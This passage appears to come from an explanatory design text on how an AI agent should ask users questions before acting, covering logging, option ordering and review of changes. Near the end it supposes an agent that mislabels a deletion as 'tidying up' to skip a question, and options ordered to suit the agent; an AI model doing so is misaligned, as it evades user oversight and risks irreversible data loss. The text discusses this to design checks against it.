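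Showing options in step 4 also makes the final text in step 6 less independent of the agent. The manager's last instruction mentioned unpaid invoices only because the agent had raised them. The log should keep the manager's first answer as the record of what they wanted unprompted, and the final text as the instruction the agent must follow. Having users write everything themselves would avoid this problem, but the manager might then never have thought about the invoices.

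Random order can lead to more mistakes, as in the shuffling example, where it produced more wrong results than putting a good best guess first. For low-stakes, reversible choices, a developer might reasonably leave the agent's best guess at the top, provided the random checks show that these guesses don't favour whatever suits the agent. For irreversible choices, random order is safer because it leads to fewer accidental deletions, even if it causes a few more mistakes overall.

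When an agent asks more questions, people may also check the results less carefully on the topics it asked about, as Zheng and colleagues found. The list of changes in step 6 should therefore cover those topics as well as the ones the agent never mentioned.

The procedure depends on sorting requests correctly in step 2, and the agent shouldn't do this alone. It could avoid asking a question by describing a deletion as "tidying up" and treating it as low-stakes. The interface should check the commands the agent is about to send to the database, whatever the agent calls them.
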